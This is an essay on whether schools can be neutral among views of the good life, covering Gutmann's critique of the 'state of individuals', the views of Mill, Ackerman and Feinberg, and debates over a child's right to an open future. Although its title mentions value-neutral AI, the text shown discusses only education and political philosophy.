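# Can schools be neutral about how to live? The "state of individuals", its critics, and claims of value-neutral AI

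## The question Gutmann asked: who may shape children's values?

Neutrality in education is the idea that schools should not favor one view of how to live over others. It appeals to many liberals, in the philosophical sense of people who give great weight to individual freedom, because citizens of a free society disagree about religion, family and work, and public schools have to teach all of their children. Some liberals add that schooling should leave each child with the widest possible choice of future lives. The American political theorist Amy Gutmann named this combined position the "state of individuals" in *Democratic Education* (1987, revised 1999) and argued that a democracy should not adopt it. Philosophers of education have debated her argument since.

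Gutmann starts from the fact that schooling is a way of ruling people. Six years after the book appeared, she recalled in *Democracy & Democratic Education* that people closely identified education with governance in the seventeenth century, when John Locke wrote about the upbringing of children, and she wanted to revive that view. In schools, the old govern the young and the knowledgeable govern the ignorant, and no child has agreed to the arrangement. Children also spend a lot of time under it. *How much time do students spend in the classroom?*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization of mostly rich countries, reports that pupils in its member countries receive on average 7,634 hours of compulsory instruction in primary and lower secondary school. The figure is 5,245 hours in Poland and 11,000 in Australia.

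This power creates a particular difficulty for a liberal state. In *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Brighouse (1998) asked what makes such a state legitimate. Liberals usually answer that its citizens must consent to it. Since nobody expects unanimity, they require only that reasonable and informed citizens would consent and that most citizens actually do. The actual consent must also be free. If a government won everyone's approval by putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply, that approval would not make it legitimate. Lessons in the government's legitimacy are not a drug, but when children who sat through them grow up and approve of the government, it is hard to tell whether they have judged it for themselves or only absorbed what they were taught. Brighouse concluded that the state may teach civic values only if it also encourages pupils to examine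 those values critically. He thought Gutmann's program fell short because it would equip pupils to question democratic values without encouraging them to do so.

If schools have this much influence, people who disagree about how to live have good reason to disagree about schools. A parent who thinks the good life means obeying God will not want the same books for their children, or perhaps even the same school, as a parent who thinks it means questioning everything. Law and Religion Forum's *Education and Belief Pluralism Part 1* (2012) recounts how the United States and the Netherlands dealt with such disagreement in opposite ways. Horace Mann, who became the first secretary of the Massachusetts Board of Education in 1837, argued that civic unity required uniform schools, and that these had to be non-sectarian, or neutral between the different views. A Dutch opponent of such schools answered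 that non-sectarian teaching was one more viewpoint, which deserved a place in education but not the only place. A grassroots movement also pushed for this kind of pluralism, and the Netherlands has now supported schools with many different religious and teaching approaches for over a hundred years.

Gutmann distrusts that solution. She wrote that handing education over to religious and ethnic groups has tended to perpetuate the hostilities between them. She cites no cases, and the Dutch record appears to be at least one counterexample.

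### Four answers

Gutmann's central question in her book is "Who should have authority to shape the education of future citizens?" (quoted for students in the philosopher Hauptli's 2026 *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* lists parents, teachers, the children themselves, the local community, and state or national government as candidates for this authority. It also repeats the political theorist Sheldon Wolin's warning that those who hold power will give a community the identity that suits their power. A companion question is where the moral limits of the authority over education lie.

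Gutmann considers four answers. In the family state, the government acts as everyone's parent, teaching all children the one way of life it considers good and training them to want it. Plato, in *The Complete Plato*, had the founders of his ideal city send everyone over ten into the country so that the founders could raise the remaining children free of their parents' habits. In the state of families, which Gutmann associates with Locke, parents hold all the authority, either because they best protect their children's interests or because they have a natural right to it. In the state of individuals, which she draws from the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill and the contemporary legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, neither the government nor parents have the right to steer children toward a way of life they favor. Gutmann's own answer is a democratic state, in which parents,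 citizens and professional educators share authority.

Gutmann defines the state of individuals by two goals: opportunity for choice and neutrality among conceptions of the good life. Educators "must not bias children's choices among good lives", in the words Hauptli quotes, and must give every child the chance to choose freely and rationally among the widest range of lives. In *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*, a review of Gutmann's book, the law professor Sherry (1988) wrote that this was perhaps the most commonly held educational theory of the time. She added that in practice it gives control to professional educators, whose supposed advantage is that they have no creed to pass on. The theory appeals to people who fear both an official creed and parents who hide every other way of life from their children, because it is meant to protect against both.

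### The terms of the dispute

In this debate, philosophers use "conception of the good" to mean a view of what makes a life worth living. Neufeld (2020), in *Political Liberalism, Autonomy, and Education*, takes his definition from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work dominates the field. Under that definition, a conception of the good is an ordered set of final aims that specifies what a person takes to be "of value in human life". It may be religious or secular. For example, one family might believe life is for serving God and ask the school to excuse its children on holy days, while another might believe life is for achievement and ask for harder mathematics. Both requests express a conception of the good, although a school official may recognize only the first as doing so.

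Autonomy is the capacity to examine one's values and live by one's own judgment of them. A Catholic pupil who studies the arguments against her church and then stays in it has exercised autonomy as fully as a classmate who leaves. Rawls distinguished this broad autonomy, which covers all of life, from a narrower political autonomy, which citizens exercise when they help make the laws they live under and can accept the reasons given for them. Neufeld describes how a school might teach only the narrow kind, without asking pupils to question their own religion. Pupils debate a question such as physician-assisted suicide and must give reasons suited to citizens of any faith or none. Classmates raise a point of order when a speaker relies only on scripture or a private philosophy.

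Gutmann doubts that a real classroom could teach children to judge political arguments without also teaching them to judge their own way of life, because the two require mostly the same skills. Neufeld concedes that some pupils will apply these skills to their own lives, but denies that they must. What pupils do after such lessons is partly an empirical question, but in Neufeld's survey of the debate, both sides argue mainly from the nature of the skills.

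Civic virtues are traits that citizens of a democracy need. Gutmann names truthfulness, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect among those that let people reason together about how to live. Supporters of civic education can disagree widely about how to teach such traits in history lessons. The political theorist William Galston, whom Brighouse quotes, thinks that few people will ever reason their way to loyalty, so children need a moralizing history with "a pantheon of heroes", even if it simplifies the past. Gutmann wants citizens who can argue respectfully, even about their country's most painful decisions. She admires a class in a Brooklyn public high school where the teacher asked whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and met each answer with "Why?" or "How do you know?"

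Perfectionism, in politics, is the view that the state may promote some ways of life because they are better. An education minister acts as a perfectionist if she makes music compulsory because she believes a life with music is better, whether or not pupils or their parents want it. She need not believe in a single best life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that a perfectionist can hold that artistic, athletic and scholarly lives are equally good, or too different to rank, and still hold that other lives are worthless. Perfectionists reject the principle that the state should stay neutral among rival understandings of the good, which Ackerman and Rawls both defended in some form.

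Political liberalism is the view that state power must be justified by reasons that citizens with different conceptions of the good can all accept. A political liberal might vote for the minister's music lessons, but he could not defend them by saying that musical lives are better. Rawls applied this requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it might not apply to a dispute over music lessons. The question of who controls a child's education is harder to exempt.

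Rawls's own school example concerns religious communities that want to live apart from the modern world. On his view, as Neufeld reports it, the state may insist that their children learn that liberty of conscience exists and that leaving one's religion is not a crime, but it must not try to make independence of mind the ideal of their whole lives. Political liberalism is therefore less demanding than a liberalism that treats autonomy as part of every good life, and an objection that succeeds against one may not apply to the other.

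### Three claims that can stand or fall separately

Critics of the state of individuals tend to treat several different complaints as one. Gutmann makes three claims, which need different kinds of argument.

One objection is that choice cannot be maximized. In a passage that Hauptli quotes, Gutmann argues that adults have to limit a child's choices before the child can choose rationally, because people need to know who they are to have a sense of what they want to become. Without that, their choices will be "endless and meaningless". This objection to the goal of the widest range of choice would apply even to a school that had no wish to favor any religion or way of life.

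Gutmann also argues that teaching cannot be neutral, because the civic virtues are bound to incline citizens toward some ways of life and away from others. In *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, Gutmann (2010) makes the more general claim that no values are culturally neutral, if that means equally acceptable or equally conducive to every culture. This definition matters because philosophers have meant at least three different things by neutrality, and a school may be neutral in one sense but not in another.

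The remaining claim is that it would be wrong to impose neutrality even if it were possible. Suppose a town's voters reject a perfectly neutral curriculum because they want the school to encourage compassion and diligence. An official who imposes it anyway is ranking freedom of choice above everything else those voters value, and Gutmann thinks defenders of neutrality have never justified doing this to citizens who reasonably care about virtue as well as freedom. Being right about the good life would not justify it either, because, as she says in the book, parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on some of their values, whether or not those values are correct.

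These claims are independent, and choice and neutrality can conflict. In Gutmann's example, which Sherry reports, Amish children may end up with a wider range of choices if their schooling is biased toward the values of the surrounding society. So a school could widen choice by taking sides, and a neutral school could leave its pupils equipped for few ways of life. Working out how to count and maximize a child's options would not show that anybody can teach neutrally. Proving that a neutral lesson is possible would not settle who has the authority to require it. And even if freedom of choice does outrank every other aim of education, which Gutmann denies, it does not follow that any school can deliver the neutrality its defenders want.

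The kinds of evidence differ too. Whether schools can maximize children's options depends largely on what counts as an option and how one compares knowing many ways of life slightly with knowing a few well. Researchers can measure in schools how lessons affect pupils' beliefs and characters. The dispute over imposing neutrality is about political authority, and no measurement of pupils will settle it. A liberal who loses the argument about maximizing can therefore still ask for schools that give each child enough choices, however many that is, and take no side among them.

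## The proposal: schools that widen choice and take no side

Liberals usually hold that nobody may rule adults without their consent, and that nobody should impose a view of the good life on someone else. Neither rule fits children. Hall (2011), in *Origins and Departures*, recalls Locke's remark that children are not born in a state of freedom and equality, though they are born to it. In many societies other people govern them for the first quarter of an average life, and without this they would never learn to govern themselves. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls the result the "liberal dilemma of childrearing": raising a child seems to consist largely of shaping what the child values, which liberals are supposed not to do to other people.

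Consent cannot solve this problem, because a baby cannot give it and a grown child's approval is suspect for the reason Brighouse gave, that the upbringing helped to produce it. Adults cannot solve it by teaching the right view of life either, because they disagree about which view that is. A Baptist and an atheist might both want a school to teach children the truth about how to live, but they would want different things taught.

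If nobody can get the child's permission, and adults don't agree on whose view of the good should prevail, an attractive option is to decide as little as possible for the child and leave the rest for the child to decide later. Mill and Ackerman, from whom Gutmann drew the state of individuals, each developed a version of this idea, as did the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who gave the best-known account of what adults owe to a child's future choices. Their versions differ more than one might expect from their shared label.

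### Mill: the state as examiner

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill denied that a parent's control over a child is a form of liberty. People should be free in their own concerns, but a father who decides about his daughter's schooling is acting for somebody else. Mill complained that his contemporaries talked as if a man's children were literally a part of him. He thought it almost self-evident that the state should compel the education of every citizen up to a certain standard. Few people in England would say so at the time, and the country did not make school attendance compulsory everywhere until 1880.

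Mill was equally firm that the state should do little of the teaching. Parents would choose their children's schools, and the government would help poorer families with the fees and pay in full for children who had nobody else to pay. He called a general system of state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and he expected whoever held power to choose the mould, whether a king, a priesthood or a majority of voters. If state schools existed at all, they should be one experiment among many, competing with the others and keeping them up to standard. He made an exception for societies too backward to provide schools in any other way.

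Mill also hoped this division of labor would end the fight among sects and parties over what the state should teach, which he thought wasted time and effort that should have gone into teaching. If the state only required education, these groups would have much less to fight over.

A government that compels education has to check that children are getting it, and it could use the check to shape opinion, so Mill described his examinations in some detail. Every child would take a reading test at a fixed early age. If the child failed, the father might have to pay a moderate fine, unless he had a good excuse, and the child might be sent to school at his expense. Children would be examined again each year on a slightly wider range of subjects, which would make a minimum of general knowledge compulsory in practice. Examinations above that minimum would be voluntary, and anyone who reached the standard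 could claim a certificate, but it would carry no legal privilege. Mill thought a government that could bar people from a profession, even teaching, for lack of a qualification would have too dangerous a power.

Mill would have limited examiners to "facts and positive science", apart from tools such as languages. They could ask about religion and politics, but only about who holds an opinion and on what grounds. An examiner could ask what Catholics believe happens to the bread at Mass, and how they argue for it, but not whether it really happens. Mill saw no reasonable objection to examining an atheist on the evidences of Christianity, as long as the atheist didn't have to profess a belief in them. He also thought a student of philosophy would be better for knowing both Locke and Kant, even if the student agreed with neither.

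An examiner could follow this rule for most questions, but it is harder to apply when people disagree about whether something is a fact. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in the same year that *On Liberty* appeared, and many families would have thought an examiner who counted evolution as positive science was taking a side. Mill gives no procedure for such cases.

The scheme also does less to widen children's choices than one might expect. Mill says that children would still grow up as churchmen (members of the Church of England) or dissenters (Protestants outside it), and that the state would only make sure they were instructed ones. Their schools could teach them their parents' religion. Mill does not say that the compulsory minimum would include disputed topics, and he wanted the higher examinations to be voluntary. A child could therefore pass every required exam without ever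 hearing a fair description of a rival creed.

### Ackerman: a coherent home, then a wider world

Fletcher (1983), in *The Watchdog of Neutrality*, described Ackerman's *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) as an attempt to prove that at least one coherent and respectable form of liberalism survives, namely Ackerman's. The book argues through imaginary conversations in which anyone whose power is questioned must give a reason for having it and may not simply silence the questioner. Ackerman's neutrality principle does not allow the holder to justify this power by saying that his conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that he is intrinsically superior to a fellow citizen, whatever anyone's conception of the good.

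Ackerman tests this on the passengers of a spaceship who are about to settle a new planet. The only resource there is "manna", which they can turn into anything they like, but there is too little to satisfy everyone. Suppose one passenger asks for a double share because she will make religious art with it, while her neighbor would waste his on parties. Her reason fails because it ranks their conceptions of the good. The neighbor answers that he is at least as good as she is and should therefore get at least as much. He has claimed no superiority over anyone, so his reason is allowed. Through exchanges like this, Ackerman arrives at equal starting shares. Critics accused him of scripting the dialogues so that rival principles could not win, and the complaint has some force against his theory of distribution. But his account of education depends only on the weaker demand that people with power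 over others justify that power without ranking ways of life.

A child will one day be able to ask her parents to justify their great power over her, and they cannot answer that their way of life is the best one. Ackerman thinks they have a neutral answer for the early years. A baby can learn to take part in conversation only among people who talk and behave consistently enough for her to understand them. If the adults around her switched to a new language and new rules every week, she would master none of them. She needs what Ackerman calls cultural coherence. Many cultures could provide it, so her parents can raise her in theirs without claiming that it is better than the neighbors'.

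The parents' appeal to their child's need for coherence gets weaker as she grows. A ten-year-old who speaks fluently and knows what her family expects of her can learn that other families expect something else and still make sense of the world. Her parents can no longer cite that need as a reason to keep those families' ideas from her. Ackerman wants schools to introduce her to a widening range of cultures and ideals, and he thinks she should choose more of what she studies as she learns what is available. He compares the system to a globe. Children land at different points, depending on the culture of their home, and educators help them explore. As adults, they may settle where they first landed or somewhere nobody has lived before.

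In his best-known sentence on education, Ackerman denies that adults may treat children as "master gardeners" would treat plants, sure of which ones are weeds and which are flowers. He thinks education should give children a sense of the very different lives they could lead. He leaves room for adults to guide children, who would never learn to speak if nobody raised them. He objects to adults suppressing a child's tastes because they think a good person would not have them. A teacher who tries to rid a pupil of a taste for prayer or motorcycles for that reason is claiming to know which lives are good. Stopping the pupil from hitting a classmate is presumably different, because the teacher can justify it as protecting the classmate.

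Ackerman had already accepted part of Gutmann's later objection that children need a settled identity before they can choose. He agrees that this is true of small children, but disagrees about how long adults may use that need as a reason.

### Feinberg: rights held in trust

Feinberg published "The Child's Right to an Open Future" in the same year as Ackerman's book. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) describes how the essay sorts moral rights into three groups. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only autonomous adults hold others, such as the right to practice a religion of their choice. The third group belongs mainly to children. It includes rights to food and shelter, which children have because they depend on adults, and what Feinberg called rights in trust. Rights in trust resemble adult freedoms, but the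 child is still too young to use them.

Feinberg compares some of a child's rights to property held in trust. A trustee may look after a house for a child who will own it outright at twenty-one, but may not sell it for his own benefit in the meantime. Feinberg's example is the right to walk down a public sidewalk. A two-month-old baby cannot walk, so nobody can violate that right today by standing in her way, but someone who cut off her legs would violate it today, years before she could have used it. Feinberg reasons in the same way about religion and work. An adult is entitled to choose her own, and other people can make that choice impossible while she is still a child, so she already has a claim against them that they leave it open. Feinberg called these claims together the right to an open future. Millum objects that amputation would wrong even a baby who was never going to walk, so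 the example may get its force from a different right.

A believer in freedom may still have reason to overrule a child's choice. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's argument that respect for the future adult's autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". A boy of thirteen may sincerely want to give up school for good, but the man he will become would lose choices that belong to him. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, notes that Feinberg's trustee has to protect the child's rights partly from the child, and presumably partly from parents as well.

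As Darby (2013) states it in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the resulting rule for parents is to do nothing that permanently closes off a child's future options, and to leave as much room as possible for personal choices in adulthood. Darby credits the bioethicist Dena Davis with developing Feinberg's idea. Writers have long applied the idea to medicine. Millum found them citing it in debates over cochlear implants for deaf children and tests for genetic diseases that appear late in life, usually on the assumption that Feinberg had proved the right exists.

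Feinberg gave the right two foundations and treated neither as more basic. One is self-determination, which entitles adults to run their own lives, even badly. The other is self-fulfilment, which involves turning one's aptitudes into talents and finding a life in which to use them. Feinberg thought people were most likely to achieve this when free to pursue it in their own way. He wrote that an education that serves self-fulfilment should send the child into the world with "as many open opportunities as possible". Elsewhere in the essay he asks for much less, saying only that adults violate the right when they close "certain key options". Millum later argued, in *No right to an open future*, that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind.

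Feinberg's account of a neutral state comes from his discussion of *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Chief Justice Warren Burger warned that two more years of compulsory school would let the state influence, or even determine, a child's religious future. Feinberg replied that a neutral state would not push the child in any direction. Ideally, it would let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work equally on her, so that her own values and talents could have the most influence on how she lived.

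Schools don't choose their books at random, but Feinberg probably used the word "random" because any assortment that somebody selects will reflect that person's preferences. "Equally" is harder to defend. Murdoch says she might let her own child encounter racist and sexist opinions a little, to strengthen more tolerant ones, but she sees no reason to give both equal exposure.

Only the state is required to be neutral. Feinberg said that parents are "permitted and indeed expected" to pass on their own values by example and precept, and he thought their closeness to their children put them in a privileged position to do so. But they may not shut everything else out. A Catholic mother can teach her son to pray and hope that he always will, as long as he also learns enough about other ways of life to be able to stop.

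Feinberg saw a difficulty in the idea that a grown woman's life can be her own work, because other people formed the self that does this work when she was small. Her parents cannot avoid the problem by aiming only at her own good, because what is good for her depends partly on which interests they encourage. Feinberg answers that she comes to shape herself gradually. Suppose a baby is born with a good ear for music. Her parents notice and buy a piano, and at eight she refuses hymns and wants to play jazz. The refusal is already partly hers, though heredity and the piano both contributed to it. At every later stage, her self is a little more her own work, and she has more say in what comes next. Murdoch finds this plausible as far as it goes. It also means that Feinberg never promised a choice free of outside influence, although critics have often read him as if he had.

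### Does one label fit all three?

In Gutmann's state of individuals, neither parents nor governments may steer children toward a particular way of life. Of the three writers, only Ackerman comes close to this rule, and even he makes an exception for a child's first years. Feinberg expects parents to steer their children, and Mill lets parents choose the school, including one that teaches their religion.

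In practice, Mill and Ackerman would disagree about school vouchers, which are public funds that parents can spend at a school of their choice. Ackerman opposed them because he expected parents to buy more of the outlook their children were already getting at home. Mill's offer to help with school fees is close to a voucher. If a poor, devout family wanted a school where every teacher shared its faith, Mill would help pay for it and Ackerman would refuse. Mill mainly feared a government that turns out identical citizens, while Ackerman worried as much about parents as about government. Sherry's observation that the state of individuals in practice hands control to professional educators is therefore a fair criticism of Ackerman but a poor one of Mill, who did not want a government even to decide who could become a teacher.

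They also want different things for the child. The language of maximizing comes from Feinberg. Mill asks for many kinds of school, which would give a society variety even if each pupil had little choice. Ackerman wants each pupil to explore widely but sets no target for how many options she should end up with. Gutmann could reasonably answer that she was constructing a type to show where a tendency in liberal thought leads, and that none of its sources had to hold every part of it. But then an argument against the type may not apply to the people she took it from.

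Mill also may not have been neutral in the first place. He titled his third chapter "Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being". He used "individuality" to mean, roughly, developing one's own character and way of living instead of copying other people's. Calling that an element of well-being implies a view about what makes a life good, and Mill held that view strongly. He wrote in the same chapter that it matters "not only what men do, but also what manner of men they are". He also used this view to argue against state schools, basing his case for diversity in education directly on what he had already said about the importance of individuality.

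Gaus (2009), in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, discusses an influential reading of Mill by the philosopher Charles Larmore, which separates the neutrality of principles from the neutrality of the reasons for adopting them. Larmore accepts that Mill's principles about when a government may interfere with people are neutral among conceptions of the good. But he thinks Mill's reason for adopting them is not neutral, because the value of individuality is itself controversial. A monk who has vowed obedience and regards self-expression as a temptation can live undisturbed under Mill's laws, but he cannot accept Mill's reason for having them. Larmore wants liberals to find "a neutral justification of neutrality" that reasonable people could accept without sharing Mill's ideal of the person. Rawls sought the same thing in his political liberalism.

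Larmore's objection does not apply to all of Mill's case about schools, because some of the arguments in *On Liberty* would appeal to the monk too. He has good reason to fear that a hostile majority will capture the schools, and that a government with power over people's minds will then take power over their bodies. He may also dislike losing lesson time to quarrels between sects. A Catholic in Victorian England could have supported Mill's examinations on these grounds while thinking individuality overrated.

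These arguments, though, are all reasons for the state not to interfere with opinion. They don't give the monk a reason to want children shown other ways of life, so the demand for wider choice needs its own defense. Mill could say that people flourish by choosing for themselves, but the monk rejects this claim. Feinberg tries to defend wider choice without it by appealing to self-determination, and Ackerman tries to do so through his dialogues. On their accounts, adults owe the child a choice even if the life she chooses turns out no better than the one she would have inherited.

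## Can a child's future options be maximized?

Adults who owe a child a choice of lives still have to decide how wide that choice should be. Feinberg's more ambitious answer is to keep as many opportunities open as possible. This sounds impartial because a school can follow it by working out which timetable leaves its pupils with the most options, without judging whether music is better than prayer.

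Suppose a school wants to maximize its pupils' future options and has 1,000 spare hours to spend on each pupil. A second language takes 600 hours, advanced mathematics 400, a musical instrument 800, competitive sport 700 and religious scholarship 900, and a pupil who stops early gets nothing useful. Language and mathematics together take exactly 1,000 hours. No other pair fits, since the next shortest, mathematics and sport, takes 1,100. If each subject opens one option, language and mathematics together open two and any other program opens only one, so the school should teach language and mathematics.

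A parent then points out that religious scholarship prepares a pupil for four careers: preacher, teacher in a religious school, judge in a religious court and translator of sacred texts. That puts religious scholarship ahead by four careers to two. The mathematics teacher answers that her subject prepares a pupil for at least five, including engineering and insurance, so the ranking changes again.

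| Program | Hours | Each subject counts once | Religious scholarship counts as four | Mathematics also counts as five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and mathematics | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Religious scholarship | 900 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Instrument | 800 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport | 700 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People count a child's options differently because they disagree about what counts as a separate option, not because they add wrongly. A believer sees preaching and judging as different lives, while an outsider may see them as one religious career. The outsider might think engineering and insurance are obviously different, but a monk might not.

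The school could weight the options instead of splitting them, but a family that thinks religious scholarship matters three times as much as anything else will get a different result from a family that thinks it hardly matters. Or the school could count only the options that pupils will lose if it does nothing. Few people who take up the violin at thirty become professionals, so this rule favors teaching the violin. It also favors whatever parents don't teach at home. A rabbi's daughter would then study every subject except religious scholarship, and her father would have some reason to call the rule biased.

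Some programs can be compared without weighting the options they offer. Language with mathematics offers everything that mathematics alone does and more, so a school that wants to maximize options should at least not waste the other 600 hours. But this reasoning doesn't work for ranking two programs that each offer something the other lacks, and those are the programs parents are most likely to quarrel about.

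Dietrich's *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority* reports that the philosopher Claudia Mills, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), criticized the idea that anyone can tell options apart and count them without relying on a particular conception of the good. The same difficulty comes up in medical ethics. Some critics say that deaf parents who deliberately conceive a deaf child close off her future, because she will not be able to take full part in hearing culture. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* discusses this criticism and raises the question of what makes one future more open than another, but sets that question aside for the sake of argument.

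### Every option, or a reasonable range?

Millum distinguished several possible meanings of a child's right to an open future. On the strong reading, adults must keep open, as far as feasible, every option the grown child would be free to choose. On the moderate reading, they must leave her a reasonable range of options and the skills to use them. A weak reading protects only her developing capacity to make her own decisions, and few philosophers would dispute that right.

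Most writers who cite Feinberg have the moderate right in mind, but Millum argued that Feinberg's method leads to the strong one. The method is to take each freedom that adults have, work out what a person needs to use it, and forbid anyone to take those things from her in childhood. Adults may join any religion and enter any trade. The method gives no reason to treat some religions or trades as more important than others, so it protects a child's ability to choose any of them later.

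If this right obliges adults to provide options, it demands more time and money than they could give. Freedom of political speech includes talking to other citizens, publishing a newspaper and broadcasting on television. Parents who had to ensure their daughter could do any of these at eighteen would have no say in how they spent their time and money. If the state took over the duty, taxpayers would face much the same demand.

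A defender could reply that parents need not provide options and must only avoid removing them. Millum offered two counterexamples. In one, a religious sect admits only people baptized as infants. Its leader offers to baptize Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home, free of charge and with no duty to attend meetings, and Graeme refuses. In the other, Shamina takes an attractive job in a different city. Her son's new school is adequate, but it has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Both children lose options they would have been free to take up as adults, and Millum found it implausible that either parent had violated their child's rights.

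The baptism case is less convincing than Shamina's. Graeme takes nothing from his daughter, and a defender could say that the sect's own rule closes the option. The case would be harder for the defender to answer if a rival sect admitted only people who had never been baptized, because Graeme could not then keep both memberships open. Shamina's case needs no such change, because she moves her son away from a school that had the lessons.

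Millum also questioned the step from adult freedoms to a child's right. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no decision about her religion, so there is none to respect. Millum granted that people who are not yet autonomous might be a special case, but he pointed out that the two sides disagree about this, so a defender of the right cannot assume it.

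The moderate reading avoids these troubles, because Shamina's son still has plenty of options, but someone has to decide what range of options is reasonable. One argument is that children need enough valuable options to make their freedoms worth having, because a right to own property, for example, is of little use to people who will never own anything. Millum thought this would probably lead to a sensible position. But it requires adults to decide which options are valuable, and so at least part of what makes a life go well, before they can say what the right includes. Feinberg's right was attractive because it seemed to settle disputes about upbringing without first answering that question, by starting from adult freedoms that almost everyone accepts.

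Mianna Lotz replied to Claudia Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). In a passage that Millum quotes, she concluded that parents should help to provide a range of "feasible and valuable options" and to develop skills such as critical reflection and looking for information. The counting problem is much less serious for her view because she doesn't ask for as many options as possible, but someone must still decide which options are valuable. Millum noticed that when Lotz works out these duties in detail, she stops using Feinberg's method and turns to other philosophers' arguments about helping people become autonomous. Lotz also argues that the right to an open future forbids atheist parents from preventing their child from attending a church meeting if the child wants to go. Millum replied that respect for what the child wants now would explain this just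 as well.

Millum took this argument further in *No right to an open future*. He argued that any justified claim made in the name of this right can be based instead on the child's interests or on other, undisputed rights. His examples came from medicine, but the point applies to schools too. A school that doesn't teach girls to read wrongs them because they need to read, and seeing this doesn't require counting the futures that reading opens.

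### The Amish and the options outside

Defenders of an open future often think the Amish are an easy case, because the wider society offers young people many more ways to live. Dietrich, who has also criticized the demand for a wide range of options, accepts that it does, but he objects that some of the options inside an Amish community don't exist outside it. Someone who grew up in a suburb can buy a farm and a horse, but she will not have grown up among people who all share one faith, or have the place in the community that comes with that childhood.

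If the Amish options were a subset, mainstream schooling would only add to the children's options, like adding the language to the mathematics. Since they are not, the schooling may take some options away from the children while it gives them others, and a state that wants to maximize options has to explain why the larger set is better. Many of the extra options will not interest a devout farmer. Dietrich concludes that the state can defend the exchange only by appealing to the ideal of an autonomous life, which makes it perfectionist. He doesn't want to take that route, because many people evidently value the security of a life that others have laid out for them, and because he thinks perfectionists tend, at least implicitly, to favor the assimilation of religious minorities. He concludes that a neutral state should largely leave the education of such communities alone.

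The exchange may be small in a particular case. An Amish girl who spends two more years at school could presumably still join her parents' church afterward, and how much each year reduces the chance that she will is an empirical question. But a state could not use the answer to work out how many secular careers make up for the loss of one way of life.

Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, understood Feinberg to mean that an option is open to a person only if it seems "live" to her, so that she can take it seriously as a possibility for her own life. An Amish boy may know that accountants exist and be able to become one, but on this view he still lacks the option if he cannot imagine himself doing it.

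Ebels-Duggan pointed out that good parents deliberately put some options out of reach in this sense. Many of them raise their children to believe that everyone deserves consideration. If they succeed, the children grow up unable to take complete selfishness seriously as a way to live, and most people would praise the parents for it. Parents therefore have to decide which options should stay within reach, and they can only use their own convictions to do it. Telling them to close only the questions that have a clear answer doesn't help, because people also disagree about which questions those are. A liberal may think that many answers to religious questions are acceptable, while the Amish think religion is as settled as the wrongness of selfishness.

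Ebels-Duggan concluded that Feinberg could allow Amish parents to teach that their life is a good one, but had to object when they taught that it was the only good one. That belief is part of their religion, so critics who object to it are saying that the Amish are wrong about how to live, and they cannot claim to be only protecting a child's freedom to choose. If the state intervenes on these grounds, it claims authority over the content of the child's values. Ebels-Duggan asked whether the state could then interfere with the Marxist upbringing that the philosopher G. A. Cohen remembered fondly. She did not claim to have settled when the state may intervene, but she argued in *Moral Education in the Liberal State* that state-sponsored schools should not all follow a single approach, and that reasonable citizens should have latitude to choose the worldview in which their children are educated.

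As she shows, every selection of options rests on convictions, but some of these convictions are far more widely shared than others. A school that teaches every child to read relies on the belief that reading is useful, which the Amish also hold. A school that tries to make every religion seem an equally real option relies on a belief that many religious people reject. Schools can also teach children about a way of life without trying to help them imagine living it, although they must still decide which ways of life to describe.

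### Who does the choosing?

Gutmann's objection concerns the person choosing, so it would hold even if someone found a fair way to count options. To choose rationally between two lives, a person must be able to say what counts in favor of one over the other. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl with no loyalties or settled tastes is deciding whether to become a nurse or a sailor. She can find out about the pay, the travel and the company, but none of these matters to her more than the rest. If she were offered a third career, she would have more facts but still no basis for choosing.

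Gutmann thinks a person needs a sense of who she is to choose rationally, and the child does not yet have one. She can get it only from people who treat some things as more important than others while she is growing up, and by the time she has it, some lives will no longer appeal to her. Adults who refuse to narrow her choices at all therefore deprive her of the ability to choose rationally, which they meant to protect.

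*The ethics of Wegovy* (Ryan and Savulescu 2025), a paper on weight-loss drugs for adolescents, describes similar accounts of autonomy, on which people can govern themselves only if they have an established "practical identity", a coherent and lasting conception of themselves. Many children do not have one yet. Even Dietrich, a neutralist, agrees that other people must to some extent form a person's core beliefs before she can deliberately change her aims. Amy Mullin, whom Ryan and Savulescu discuss, thinks even very young children can be autonomous when they act for the sake of what they deeply care about, such as the people they love. If she is right, children are ready to make some choices much sooner than the practical identity accounts imply, but they still learn what to care about partly from others.

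A maximizer can reply that giving a child an identity changes what she wants, and that she can want fewer things while still being able to do just as many. Millum similarly distinguished options from preferences. Explaining the evidence on alcohol and cancer may make a man stop wanting whisky, but it does not violate his rights. So a child's right that is based on the freedoms adults have cannot forbid adults to shape her preferences, though they may still wrong her by the methods they use.

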